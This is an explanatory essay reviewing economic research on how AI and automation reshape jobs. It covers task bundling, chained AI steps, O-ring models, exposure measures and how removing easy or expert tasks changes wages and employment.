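But these were not craft jobs in the sense used here. Training took 3 to 30 days, and no step scored above 5 on the skill scale. The study compares more and less demanding jobs on a production line, so it gives only indirect evidence of what would happen to a toolmaker. It also measures the number of workers needed for a fixed output, so it cannot show whether lower costs led the firms to sell more and hire more people.

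### Why splitting a job is expensive

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited how far employers could divide work. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy added another limit in 1992. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a trade-off between the gains from greater specialisation and the cost of coordinating the specialists.

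Part of the cost of handing a task to a machine is visible in factories. In the optoelectronics data, the time operators spent loading and unloading machines often came to more than 10% of the cost of a step. Office workers also have to hand over information, because whoever receives half-finished work needs to know what the last person did, why, and what is still missing.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, point out that the time and effort needed to hand over a task depend on where in the work the handoff comes. A signed-off specification is easy to pass on, whereas someone who takes over in the middle of an analysis has to reconstruct the reasoning. They use the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. The university could pay someone else less to do it, but the class would have to wait while the professor found that person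 and explained what to wipe.

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) base a theory of which jobs survive AI on this cost. They call the tasks in a job a bundle, which is weak if splitting them costs little and strong if it costs a lot. In their two-task model, AI can either help a person with one of the tasks or do that task alone while the person does the other. AI takes over the task and the job narrows if the bundle is weak, but if it is strong, the person keeps both tasks and AI makes them better at the job.

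Luis Garicano writes in *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, that a bundle of tasks can be strong because doing one task sometimes improves another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who has seen only the image, so giving the conversation to someone else would make the reading worse.

Liability can also be a reason to keep tasks together. If AI drafts a set of accounts and a person signs them, it may be hard to tell which of them caused an error, but clients and regulators want someone to be responsible. An accountant who is responsible for the accounts will want to check all of them, which adds to c.

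A third reason is that nobody may know in advance which tasks a customer will need. A customer who rings about a simple bug may turn out to have a complicated account problem. Suppose software could take over the first minute of each call, saving 42 cents of a worker's time at $25 an hour. If four calls in ten then need a person, who spends three minutes finding out what has already happened, the extra time costs an average of 50 cents per call. The firm would save money by letting one person handle the whole call. Yanhui Wu found a similar concern at a Chinese customer-service firm that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. A manager there said "the coordination cost would be too high" if the firm separated the routine work from the delicate work.

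The evidence from real occupations is thinner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by 5% over the decade to 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%. Garicano attributes the difference to how strongly each job's tasks are bundled. He also describes flight and hotel booking as a weak bundle, and notes that employment at American travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000.

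These cases make the idea plausible, but they don't test it. Garicano classified travel agents' work after most of the jobs had gone, when it was easy to call the bundle weak. A better test would measure the cost of splitting jobs before a technology arrived, then see which jobs shrank. Garicano accepts in *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), the summary of his talk at Markus’ Academy, that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

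A job can be a strong bundle without being a craft job. A toolmaker's tasks are hard to separate because the cutting reveals faults in the plan, but the law may bind an accountant's tasks together even where another person could do some of them equally well. If the rules on who may sign changed, the accountant's bundle could weaken immediately, without any improvement in AI.

### When machines take several steps at once

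Demirer and colleagues show how dependence between tasks can make them easier to automate, though so far it has seemed to make them harder to automate. When a machine does only one step, a person has to check the result and pass it on. If that is expensive, a firm can avoid some of the cost by giving the machine the neighbouring steps too.

In one model of automation, work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and then check the result. The firm can also let AI do several steps in a row, called an AI chain, and have a person check only the final output. For example, a data scientist might ask AI for a finished report and leave it to fetch the data and run the analysis.

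If the check takes time t and AI completes each step with probability q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time for a chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the person has to keep checking and asking again until every step comes out right. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone on this step | Better performer for this step alone |
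|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If the firm chooses the better performer for each step, the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4. If it gives AI all three steps and checks only the last, AI succeeds about once in four attempts. Each check takes 4, so the expected total is 15.6. The firm automates step B even though a person would do it in about half the time it takes with AI alone. Step B lies between a time-consuming step that AI does reliably and a final result that is quick to check, and a person who did B would break the chain of AI steps.

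A job whose tasks depend closely on each other may resist AI while some of them are beyond it, then lose several at once when AI improves. This is a serious problem for the idea that joining many tasks protects a worker. In another example, with one hard step and one easy step, a firm uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92 it uses AI only for the easy step, and above that it uses AI for both.

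The result depends on a low checking cost, though. In the three-step example, if checking the final output took more than about 10 instead of 4, the full chain would cost more than choosing a person or a machine for each step separately. The model also assumes that the person recognises every failure and that a failed attempt wastes only checking time. These assumptions suit code that either passes its tests or doesn't better than they suit a die, where an error in the first cut may appear only after the shop has spoiled the steel.

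The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, doing all four by hand is cheapest, at a total cost of 28. If the two steps that AI does better are adjacent, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can therefore have very different amounts of automation.

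They looked for these patterns in data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They matched the data to the tasks of 872 occupations in O*NET. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to put the tasks in order. They repeated two of their three tests on 525 groups of business steps that practitioners had already ordered.

Tasks that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. The average run of these tasks in the O*NET data was 1.45 tasks long, which is longer than in random orderings of the tasks, but long runs were rare. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was, compared with similar tasks or with tasks in related occupations. AI use two tasks away made no clear difference. In the business processes, people used AI less where the steps suited to it were scattered, but this effect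 was not clear across the O*NET occupations.

These are associations, and they may arise because neighbouring tasks resemble each other. The usage data also sort separate conversations by type of task, so two neighbouring tasks could both count as done by AI because people at different firms asked for help with them. The data therefore cannot show that any one firm had joined the tasks in a chain.

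### Redrawing the job

Demirer and colleagues extend their model to let a firm that has automated some tasks also change how the remaining tasks are grouped into jobs. In this extension, a worker's hourly pay is the sum of the skills the job's tasks require, and the firm pays it for all hours worked, including time spent handing over work. A broad job is expensive because the firm pays for every skill while the worker uses one at a time. Narrow jobs avoid this but need more hand-overs.

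In one example with three tasks, the first needs a skill level of 3 and takes one hour, the second needs a level of 1 and takes two hours, and the third needs a level of 2 and takes two hours. Handing off the work takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second.

| Jobs | Cost if hand-overs take no time | Cost with hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
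| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | 16 | 18 |
| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 |
| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

If hand-overs took no time, the firm would divide the work completely. Because they do take time, it keeps the first two tasks together to avoid paying a highly skilled worker for three hours of explaining. Now suppose AI does most of the first task, so that the skill needed falls from 3 to 1 while all the times stay the same. Complete division then costs 10.5 and keeping the first two tasks together costs 11, so the firm splits the job. With other numbers, AI could make a broad job cheaper by reducing the skills that the firm pays for while the worker isn't using them. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower, and they had no data to test this part of the model.

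*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a job whose wage depends on its most expert task. An employer who adds easy tasks to that job therefore pays an expert's wage for easy work. But if the employer divides the tasks among several workers, each has to reconstruct what the previous one knew. Gans predicts that automation will split a job if the machine has standard inputs and outputs, because other workers can then supply the machine and use what it produces without knowing the rest of the work. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, automation tends to widen the operator's job.

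A lawyer might use AI to search thousands of documents for evidence. If the search needs only a list of names and dates, a firm can set it up as a separate service. If each result suggests a new question about the case, the lawyer will probably run the search personally, including work that a junior colleague used to do. In theoretical work, Gans finds that a strong bundle can in this way preserve the expert's job while eliminating the less expert one. His theory also implies that AI could change jobs without automating any task, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another left off.

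Early data from job postings suggest that some jobs are getting broader. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared AI-related postings on Upwork with other postings. The AI-related postings asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. They listed slightly more tasks on average and combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI, even compared with other projects of similar size. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of others in the same category and month.

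This comparison doesn't follow the same job before and after AI. Clients who ask for AI may already have more ambitious projects, and the classification also includes people hired to build AI systems. Chin and colleagues say that direct evidence on how AI changes the bundles of tasks in real projects is still limited.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, found that the fastest-emerging combinations joined technical work to coordination, documentation or compliance. Advertisements for equipment operators, for example, increasingly listed safety and risk management as well. An advertisement lists what an employer wants, which may differ from what the worker does. The study's ranking also favoured combinations that had been rare, so it is better for identifying new kinds of job than for counting the workers in them.

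## Why automating one task ends a narrow job but not a broad one

Once a machine packs all the shirts, a textile factory can stop paying its packers. If a machine takes over one of a toolmaker's twenty tasks, the shop still needs the toolmaker for the other nineteen and may not save any wages. Imas and Shukla (2026) conclude in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* that firms have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks, because a firm saves a whole wage only when it has automated every task in the job.

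The two economists imagine a task that costs $10 million to automate, including buying the software, training people and connecting the software to the firm's other systems. The firm has much more reason to pay if this is the only task in the job that still needs a person than if nineteen other tasks do too.

Suppose a firm can automate a task for $10 million, and the 200 workers who do it each cost $50,000 a year. If the task is their whole job, automating it saves $10 million a year, and the firm recovers its investment in one year. If the task takes up a twentieth of their time, the firm saves at most $500,000 a year and needs at least twenty years to recover the investment. To save even that much, it must be able to dismiss ten workers and divide their other work among the remaining 190.

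If software saves each accountant a twentieth of their time, a firm with 200 accountants in one building could probably dismiss ten of them. A firm with one accountant in each of 200 branches couldn't, because each branch would still need its accountant for the remaining work. So the argument that automating one task doesn't end a broad job is strongest where workers can't easily cover for each other. In a large office, job losses depend more on the hours a machine saves than on the number of tasks in each job.

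Imas and Shukla contrast America's roughly three million truck drivers with management consultants. Long-haul drivers have one main task, driving, while other people handle the loading and logistics. Consultants have at least seven or eight, including research, data analysis, presentations and looking after clients. Consultants usually score well above drivers on measures of exposure to AI, but Imas and Shukla think the drivers are in more danger. A haulage company that automates driving no longer needs drivers, but a consulting firm that automates its slides still needs consultants for their other tasks.

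This comparison counts driving as one task, but it could just as well be several, such as keeping to a lane, merging and reversing into a loading bay. The driver's risk of being replaced depends on whether one machine can do all of them, which a list of tasks doesn't show. Driving a truck is also harder to learn than packing shirts, so the job is narrow only in its number of tasks.

### How the remaining tasks gain value

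In many jobs, the tasks depend on each other. For example, a toolmaker's excellent plan is of little use if the cutting is bad. Counting tasks as separate items ignores this dependence, because it assumes that removing one leaves the others unchanged.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled work in which one bad step can ruin the product. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The success rates of the steps multiply, so a worker who gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time makes a good product 90% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is only 60%. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied the idea to automation. If a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

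In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a single job in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. A machine can take over a task and do it at a fixed quality, which leaves the worker more time for the others. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

In a simple version, the quality of a task equals the hours the worker spends on it. With h hours and n tasks, output is

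(h/n)ⁿ

After machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output is

θᵏ × (h/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has five hours for a job with five tasks and spends an hour on each. Every task has a quality of 1, and output, the product of the five qualities, is also 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.8, the worker has 75 minutes for each of the other four, and their quality rises to 1.25. Output almost doubles, to 0.8 × 1.25⁴, or about 1.95, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Any machine with a quality above about 0.41 would have raised output.

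The firm can go on automating with machines of the same quality:

| Tasks done by machines | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.05 |
| 5 | none | 0.33 |

Output is highest when machines do three of the five tasks, and it falls sharply if they do all five. In a job with only one task, the same machine would lower output from 1 to 0.8, because the worker would have no other task to improve. But the firm would save the whole wage, so it might well accept work that is a fifth worse. A mediocre machine can therefore eliminate a narrow job when it would only make a broad one more productive.

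Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve gradually. Suppose each machine costs 0.97 units of output. One machine raises output by 0.95, so it isn't worth buying alone. Two machines raise output by 1.96 and cost 1.94, so the firm should buy both. The second machine adds more output than the first because the worker can concentrate the time it frees on only three remaining tasks.

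Many exposure indices add up a job's tasks and would score this job as 20% exposed after the first machine. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, because they leave out what the worker does with the freed time.

### Why the example is generous

The example assumes that spending 25% longer on a task makes the result 25% better. But a toolmaker who has already ground a face to the right size gains little from another fifteen minutes. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output would reach 1.25 instead of 1.95, and the machine would help only if its quality were above 0.64. If extra time made no difference, output would fall to 0.8.

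Much of the gain also comes from assuming that task qualities multiply. If they were added instead, the job's output would rise from 5 to 5.8, or by 16%. Most jobs probably fall between adding and multiplying, since a late expense report doesn't ruin a consultant's advice.

The machine in the example needs no supervision, but Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, point out that people have to instruct AI and review its work, which takes time from their own tasks. If supervising the machine took half of the hour it saves, output would be 1.28. If it took more than about 46 minutes, the worker would produce more without the machine.

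Workers may also keep doing a task that a machine could do because it teaches them something useful for other tasks. *Workflows and Automation*, a theoretical paper, predicts that automating the first few tasks in a group of such tasks will hardly change output, because workers will still do some of them to learn from them, and that automating the rest will have a larger effect. In the O-ring example, by contrast, even the first machine nearly doubles output.

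Finally, the example keeps the job's boundaries fixed, although automation can move them, as in the model by Gans.

### Average and concentrated exposure

If workers gain from concentrating on the tasks that remain, a technology that strongly affects a few tasks should be better for them than one that slightly affects every task. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, tested this prediction on American occupations between 1850 and 2020.

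Official descriptions of what these workers did go back only to 1939, so Schmidt and colleagues had a language model search the web and list the tasks of each occupation in each decade, about fourteen per occupation. They had another model summarise some 12 million patents, then compared the summaries with the tasks by meaning. A task counted as exposed to a patent if their similarity was in the top 5%.

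For an occupation with J tasks, whose exposures are e₁ to e_J, they calculated the average exposure,

m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_J) / J

and its concentration,

C = [(e₁ − m)² + (e₂ − m)² + … + (e_J − m)²] / J

If all five tasks in a job have an exposure of 0.2, the average is 0.2 and the concentration is 0. If one task has an exposure of 1 and the other four have an exposure of 0, the average is still 0.2 but the concentration is 0.16. A job with one task has a concentration of 0, so it can never benefit from this effect.

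For example, an 1883 sewing machine patent was most similar to the work of sewing machine operators. Tailors were less exposed on average, and their exposure was concentrated in particular tasks.

Among occupations with the same concentration, employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade in those whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an occupation and the mean). Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew 6 to 7 points more in those whose concentration was one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation of employment growth across occupations was about 75 points, so most of the variation had other causes.

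Occupations with high average exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure, which partly offsets the effect of high average exposure on growth. When Schmidt and colleagues left concentration out of the calculation, occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher grew only 6 to 7 points less.

Inventors may target occupations where workers are scarce, which would distort these comparisons. The results hardly changed when Schmidt and colleagues allowed for this by predicting inventions in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. Advances in data storage, for instance, helped them predict inventions in computing during the 1980s and 1990s.

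The results for 1880 to 1920 are much weaker and not clearly different from zero. Schmidt and colleagues suggest several reasons. New technology may have helped workers more in those decades, railways expanded the market for factory goods, and immigration and the division of labour changed who could do the work. The census also often gave factory jobs different codes from the craft jobs they replaced, making occupations hard to follow over time. The claim about narrow jobs therefore has little support from a period when factories were replacing craft workers on a large scale.

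The evidence on concentration is also less robust than the evidence on average exposure. When Schmidt and colleagues controlled for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved, the effect of average exposure shrank a little, while the effect of concentration fell sharply and became imprecise. Occupations with concentrated exposure may have grown partly because they involved less manual work, since the exposure of manual work to technology was associated with falling employment throughout the period.

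Economists who discussed the paper objected that it gives every task the same weight, so something a nurse does for ten minutes a week could count as much as caring for patients. Schmidt replied that important activities tend to appear as several entries on the list. His co-author Dimitris Papanikolaou acknowledged that researchers have to decide how finely to divide the work. Running a regression and drafting a paper could be two tasks or parts of a single task called research. A patent's similarity to a task also doesn't show whether the invention replaces workers or helps them.

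Concentrated exposure benefited younger workers more than older ones. Over ten years, one standard deviation more concentration was associated with about 15 points more employment growth among workers who were 16 to 25 at the start, compared with 7 points among those who were 46 to 65. Older workers also lost the most from average exposure, especially over twenty years. Schmidt and colleagues think this is because older workers are more likely to have skills tied to the old technology. Some of the most experienced workers may therefore lose their jobs even when a broad occupation survives.

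### AI inside firms

Patents show what people invented, but not which firms used it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied how firms used AI between 2010 and 2023. They searched CVs for the employees who built AI systems, worked out what the systems did, and matched those uses to the tasks of each occupation in the firm.

Firms that adopt AI may have been growing at a different rate anyway. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked at which universities each firm had traditionally hired from. If those universities later produced more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

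When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, demand for the related skills in the firm's job advertisements fell by 2%. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in the concentration of exposure raised that share by about 7.5%. As in the patent study, the gain from concentration was about half the loss from average exposure.

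Well-paid occupations were the most exposed to AI, but they also gained the most from having that exposure concentrated in a few tasks. Within firms, employment in occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, and they employed more of these well-paid workers. Once Hampole and colleagues included this growth, exposed well-paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years.

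The two studies share three authors and use essentially the same model, so they are not independent. They support the idea that workers gain from having other tasks to turn to, but neither compares jobs by their number of tasks, so they don't directly test whether narrow jobs disappear first. The study by Hampole and colleagues also stops in 2023, which leaves out most of the effect of generative AI, and its method misses firms that buy AI from outside.

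### How much more customers buy

In the textile factory, the productivity effect depended on how many more shirts customers bought. When a machine makes the workers in a broad job more productive, the effect also depends on how much more customers buy.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." For lawyers, that could mean spending the whole day on strategy and clients. But if each case takes a tenth of the time it did before, clients have to bring ten times as many cases to keep all the lawyers busy.

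Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Take a firm with 100 workers in the five-task job. One machine raises each worker's output from 1 to 1.95. If the price falls in proportion, and the machine's own cost is negligible, the number of workers the firm needs is

100 × 1.95^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Workers needed |
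|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 51 |
| 0.5 | +40% | 72 |
| 1 | +95% | 100 |
| 1.5 | +173% | 140 |

If customers buy no more than before, almost half the jobs disappear, even though the machine took over only a fifth of the tasks. The focus mechanism makes the loss worse in this case because each remaining worker gets much more done. Gans and Goldfarb's claim that exposure indices overstate displacement therefore depends on demand as well as on how the tasks fit together.

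The table treats better work and more work as the same thing, which is reasonable for shirts but less so for a lawsuit. A client who wants a better-prepared case may pay for the same number of hours as before, in which case nobody loses their job.

Schmidt and colleagues found some evidence that demand does respond. In industries where the growth in relevant patents was one standard deviation higher, employment grew by about 8 to 10 points more over the next decade. This compares industries with each other, so it can't show whether technology raised or lowered employment overall. It is also weak evidence about any particular occupation, since the industry may have hired people in other occupations.

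### When the last tasks go together

A broad job protects its holder only while at least one task still needs a person. In the five-task example, suppose machines already do four tasks, and the worker spends all five hours on the last one, at a quality of 5. If the firm gives that task to a machine too, it loses some output but saves the wage. How much output it loses depends on the quality of the machines:

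| Quality of the machines | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 405 | 243 | 162 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4.5 | 2,050 | 1,845 | 205 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 |

The worker's contribution grows until the machines reach a quality of 4, then falls to nothing by 5. The firm would dismiss the worker before quality reached 5, once the worker's extra output was worth less than the wage. These numbers are unrealistically large, and the price would fall long before output had grown a thousandfold. But the example shows how steady progress in machines could first raise a worker's value and then quickly eliminate it.

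A reader commenting on Imas and Shukla's essay drew a similar conclusion from their argument about incentives. Firms have little reason to pay to automate one of twenty tasks, but once tools developed elsewhere can do nineteen, automating the twentieth is worth a large investment. Workers in broad jobs would become "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Generative AI makes this easier to imagine, because one developer can automate many tasks for thousands of employers at once. The AI chains that Demirer and colleagues studied could have the same effect.

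Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, applies this argument to the whole economy. As long as production still needs people for some tasks, the value of an extra hour of work grows as fast as output. Once machines can do everything, an hour of work is worth only the computing power it saves, however rich the economy becomes. People could still work, but their work would make little difference to the economy.

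Wages could come under pressure earlier. Gans notes that when full automation becomes a credible threat, the worker may be contributing more than ever, but the employer has a better alternative. The effect on pay is then hard to predict.

Radiology suggests that a job can also last longer than a list of its tasks would imply. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that the number of radiologists was growing, although he knew of no identified task at which they beat AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rising demand for scans or rules about who may sign a diagnosis could explain this. Narayanan suspects that the lists of tasks are incomplete. He thinks most people would deny that a set of well-defined tasks could capture their own job, but find it plausible for jobs they know less well.

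## How wages change when the easy or the expert tasks are removed

After a machine takes over part of a job, the remaining work may pay better or worse than the job did before. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that this depends on whether the machine took the easy tasks or the hard ones. Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Around 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables, while inventory clerks checked stock, listed it and worked out prices. Much of the work in both jobs followed rules that programmers could write down, so most economic models would predict that automation would affect both similarly.

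| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Change | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In inflation-adjusted wages, inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned almost 50% more.

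Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain the difference by which tasks computers left for workers. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, so accounting clerks spent more of their time on difficult reconciliations. Handheld scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had once required training, so inventory clerks mostly counted and shelved items.

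Automation is expertise-raising if it removes a job's easier tasks, which makes the remaining work harder on average, and expertise-lowering if it removes the harder ones.

### Who can do the job

In Autor and Thompson's model, every task ranks on a single scale of expertise. Workers can do any task up to their own level and none above it. They must also do every task in the job that a machine doesn't do, so entering an occupation requires enough expertise for its hardest remaining task.

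Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and 100 workers are spread evenly along it. An inventory clerk's hardest task, working out prices, is at level 3, and the other tasks are at 0. An accounting clerk also does some calculations at level 3, but has to resolve discrepancies too, which is a level 6 task. Now suppose new software can do every task up to level 3.

| | Hardest task before | Workers qualified before | Hardest task after | Workers qualified after |
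|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory clerk | 3 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Accounting clerk | 6 | 40 | 6 | 40 |

The software does the hardest part of the inventory clerk's job but only an easy part of the accounting clerk's. Anyone can now be an inventory clerk, so people move into the job until it pays no more than other unskilled work. Accounting clerks get more done with the software, and nobody new can compete with them, so their pay rises.

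In the model, machines gradually take on harder tasks. An occupation's pay rises as machines get closer to doing its hardest task and drops suddenly when they can do it. Employment jumps at the same moment, because people without the old skill can now do the work, and then slowly declines as machines open up other jobs.

But the model doesn't fully explain why the number of accounting clerks fell by a third. In the example, 40 workers are qualified both before and after the easy tasks are removed, because removing them doesn't make the hardest task any harder. In the model, employment in such an occupation falls only relative to the jobs that have become easier to enter.

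One possible reason is that a clerk who was good at filing and passable at reconciliation could hold the old job but not the new one. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone who qualifies is equally good. Another possible reason is that each clerk got through more work and businesses didn't need that much more bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson assume that demand grows enough to prevent this, but accept it as a plausible alternative explanation.

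### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task required. Specialists use words that most other people rarely see, such as "conduit" for electricians. A word therefore counted as more expert if it was rare in ordinary reading and appeared mainly in texts on one subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". Because some rare words, such as "mop", describe simple things, Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know.

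A task's score was the average of its words' scores, and an occupation's score was the average of its tasks' scores. Autor and Thompson then used a language model to compare the meanings of tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O*NET, and sorted the tasks into those that had disappeared, survived or been added. For example, file clerks had stopped punching cards and started entering data into computer systems.

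The scores predict pay fairly well. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid roughly 31% more, or 17% more after accounting for workers' schooling. But some scores look wrong. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, and executives score too low because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

The method may also undervalue craft, because skills that workers can't put into words won't add rare words to a job description. Carpenters score about average, and hand moulders and shapers score well below electrical equipment assemblers.

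### What changed between 1980 and 2018

Autor and Thompson compared changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment within twelve broad groups of occupations. The figures below are changes over a decade, relative to other occupations.

| Change in the occupation | Hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | about +2% | about −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10%, with no change in average expertise | about +3% | about +14% |

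Greater expertise raises wages and lowers employment, as the model predicts, while having more tasks raises both. When a machine takes over easy tasks, the remaining work is more expert, which tends to raise pay, but the loss of tasks tends to lower it. By these estimates, if an occupation lost a tenth of its tasks, its average expertise would have to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to keep its relative pay the same. This may overstate the rise needed, because when Autor and Thompson looked at lost and added tasks separately, the pay penalty for losing tasks was not clearly different from zero.

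Changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that the other factors left unexplained. The comparison also can't show that the change in tasks caused the change in pay.

To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson used the decline of routine tasks, which fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to less than a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if all the routine tasks of 1977 had disappeared. Relative pay rose in occupations where this would have raised average expertise and fell where it would have lowered it. This supports the model, although the differences in pay were much larger than the measured changes in expertise would imply. The word scores may be too noisy to capture the full change in expertise, or something else about these occupations may have affected their pay.

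In this test, Autor and Thompson found the predicted effect on employment only after they left out four occupations: telephone operators, lathe and milling machine operators, textile machine operators and office machine operators. Employment in all four had collapsed, which they attribute to automation and trade. They point out that these cases contradict their model, which assumes every job includes some simple work that no machine can do.

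### Narrow jobs and craft jobs

Those four occupations may be the most important in the study for the claim that narrow jobs are easier to automate. Workers whose only task is automated, like the textile factory's packers, have no harder work to concentrate on, so their expertise can't become scarcer. The routine-task test also excluded typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all their listed tasks were routine and none remained to measure. The model is therefore of little use for understanding the narrowest jobs.

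Automation can lower wages in narrow jobs that survive it. According to Autor and Thompson, the routine tasks in repetitive assembly and basic clerical work were often the most expert ones. Suppose each packer in a shirt factory also has to judge which sleeve fits which shirt, and a scanner takes over that task. The factory still needs packers, but it can hire anyone, so the small wage premium for knowing the sizes disappears.

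Autor and Thompson think something similar happened in Amazon's warehouses when software took over most of the thinking. They expect the opposite effect now that robots are taking over the physical work. The remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

Automation can make a craft worker's expertise more or less valuable, depending on which tasks it removes. If software writes a toolmaker's records and a machine makes the rough cuts, the toolmaker spends more time planning and fitting, and the expertise needed for those tasks becomes more valuable. If a computer-controlled machine plans and makes the precise cuts, leaving a person to load the steel, people with much less training can do the job. Taxi drivers lost their core expertise in this way. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that satellite navigation replaced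 drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to lower pay and many more drivers.

This complicates the finding that workers do better when a technology affects only a few of their tasks. A toolmaker whose record-keeping is automated and one whose precise cutting is automated could have equally concentrated exposure, but only the first keeps the skill that employers pay extra for.

A craft can "keep its value" while employing fewer people at higher pay. Accounting clerks' hourly pay rose by 39%, but their number fell so much that their combined hourly pay fell by about 5%. The combined pay of inventory clerks more than doubled.

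The 39% is also a change in the occupation's average pay, not the raise a typical clerk received. Autor and Thompson followed occupations rather than people, so the average could have risen partly because the least skilled clerks left or because employers hired more skilled replacements. They tried to separate these effects from higher pay for the same kind of worker, but their estimates were too imprecise to do so.

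### Why skill in the remaining tasks can become more valuable

In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) give another reason why pay might rise, whether or not the machine took the easy tasks. As in the O-ring model, they assume that a mistake in one task reduces the value of all the others. When machines raise the amount a firm could produce, each human mistake wastes more output, so the firm has a reason to hire more skilled people or to pay its workers more for careful work.

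Their historical example is nineteenth-century American cotton weavers, most of them young women. Power looms wove the cloth, but the weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, straighten the cloth's edges and mend broken threads. New weavers quadrupled their hourly output over about a year, although people called the work unskilled. Including the output lost while they learned, training them cost about as much as a tradesman's apprenticeship.

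As inventors automated more of these tasks, each weaver looked after more looms. Slow or careless work on the remaining tasks then cost the mill more, and weavers' real pay rose substantially. The labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98% over the century, and about a quarter of that fall came from better work by the weavers. A job with few tasks can therefore still require skill, even as automation removes some of them.

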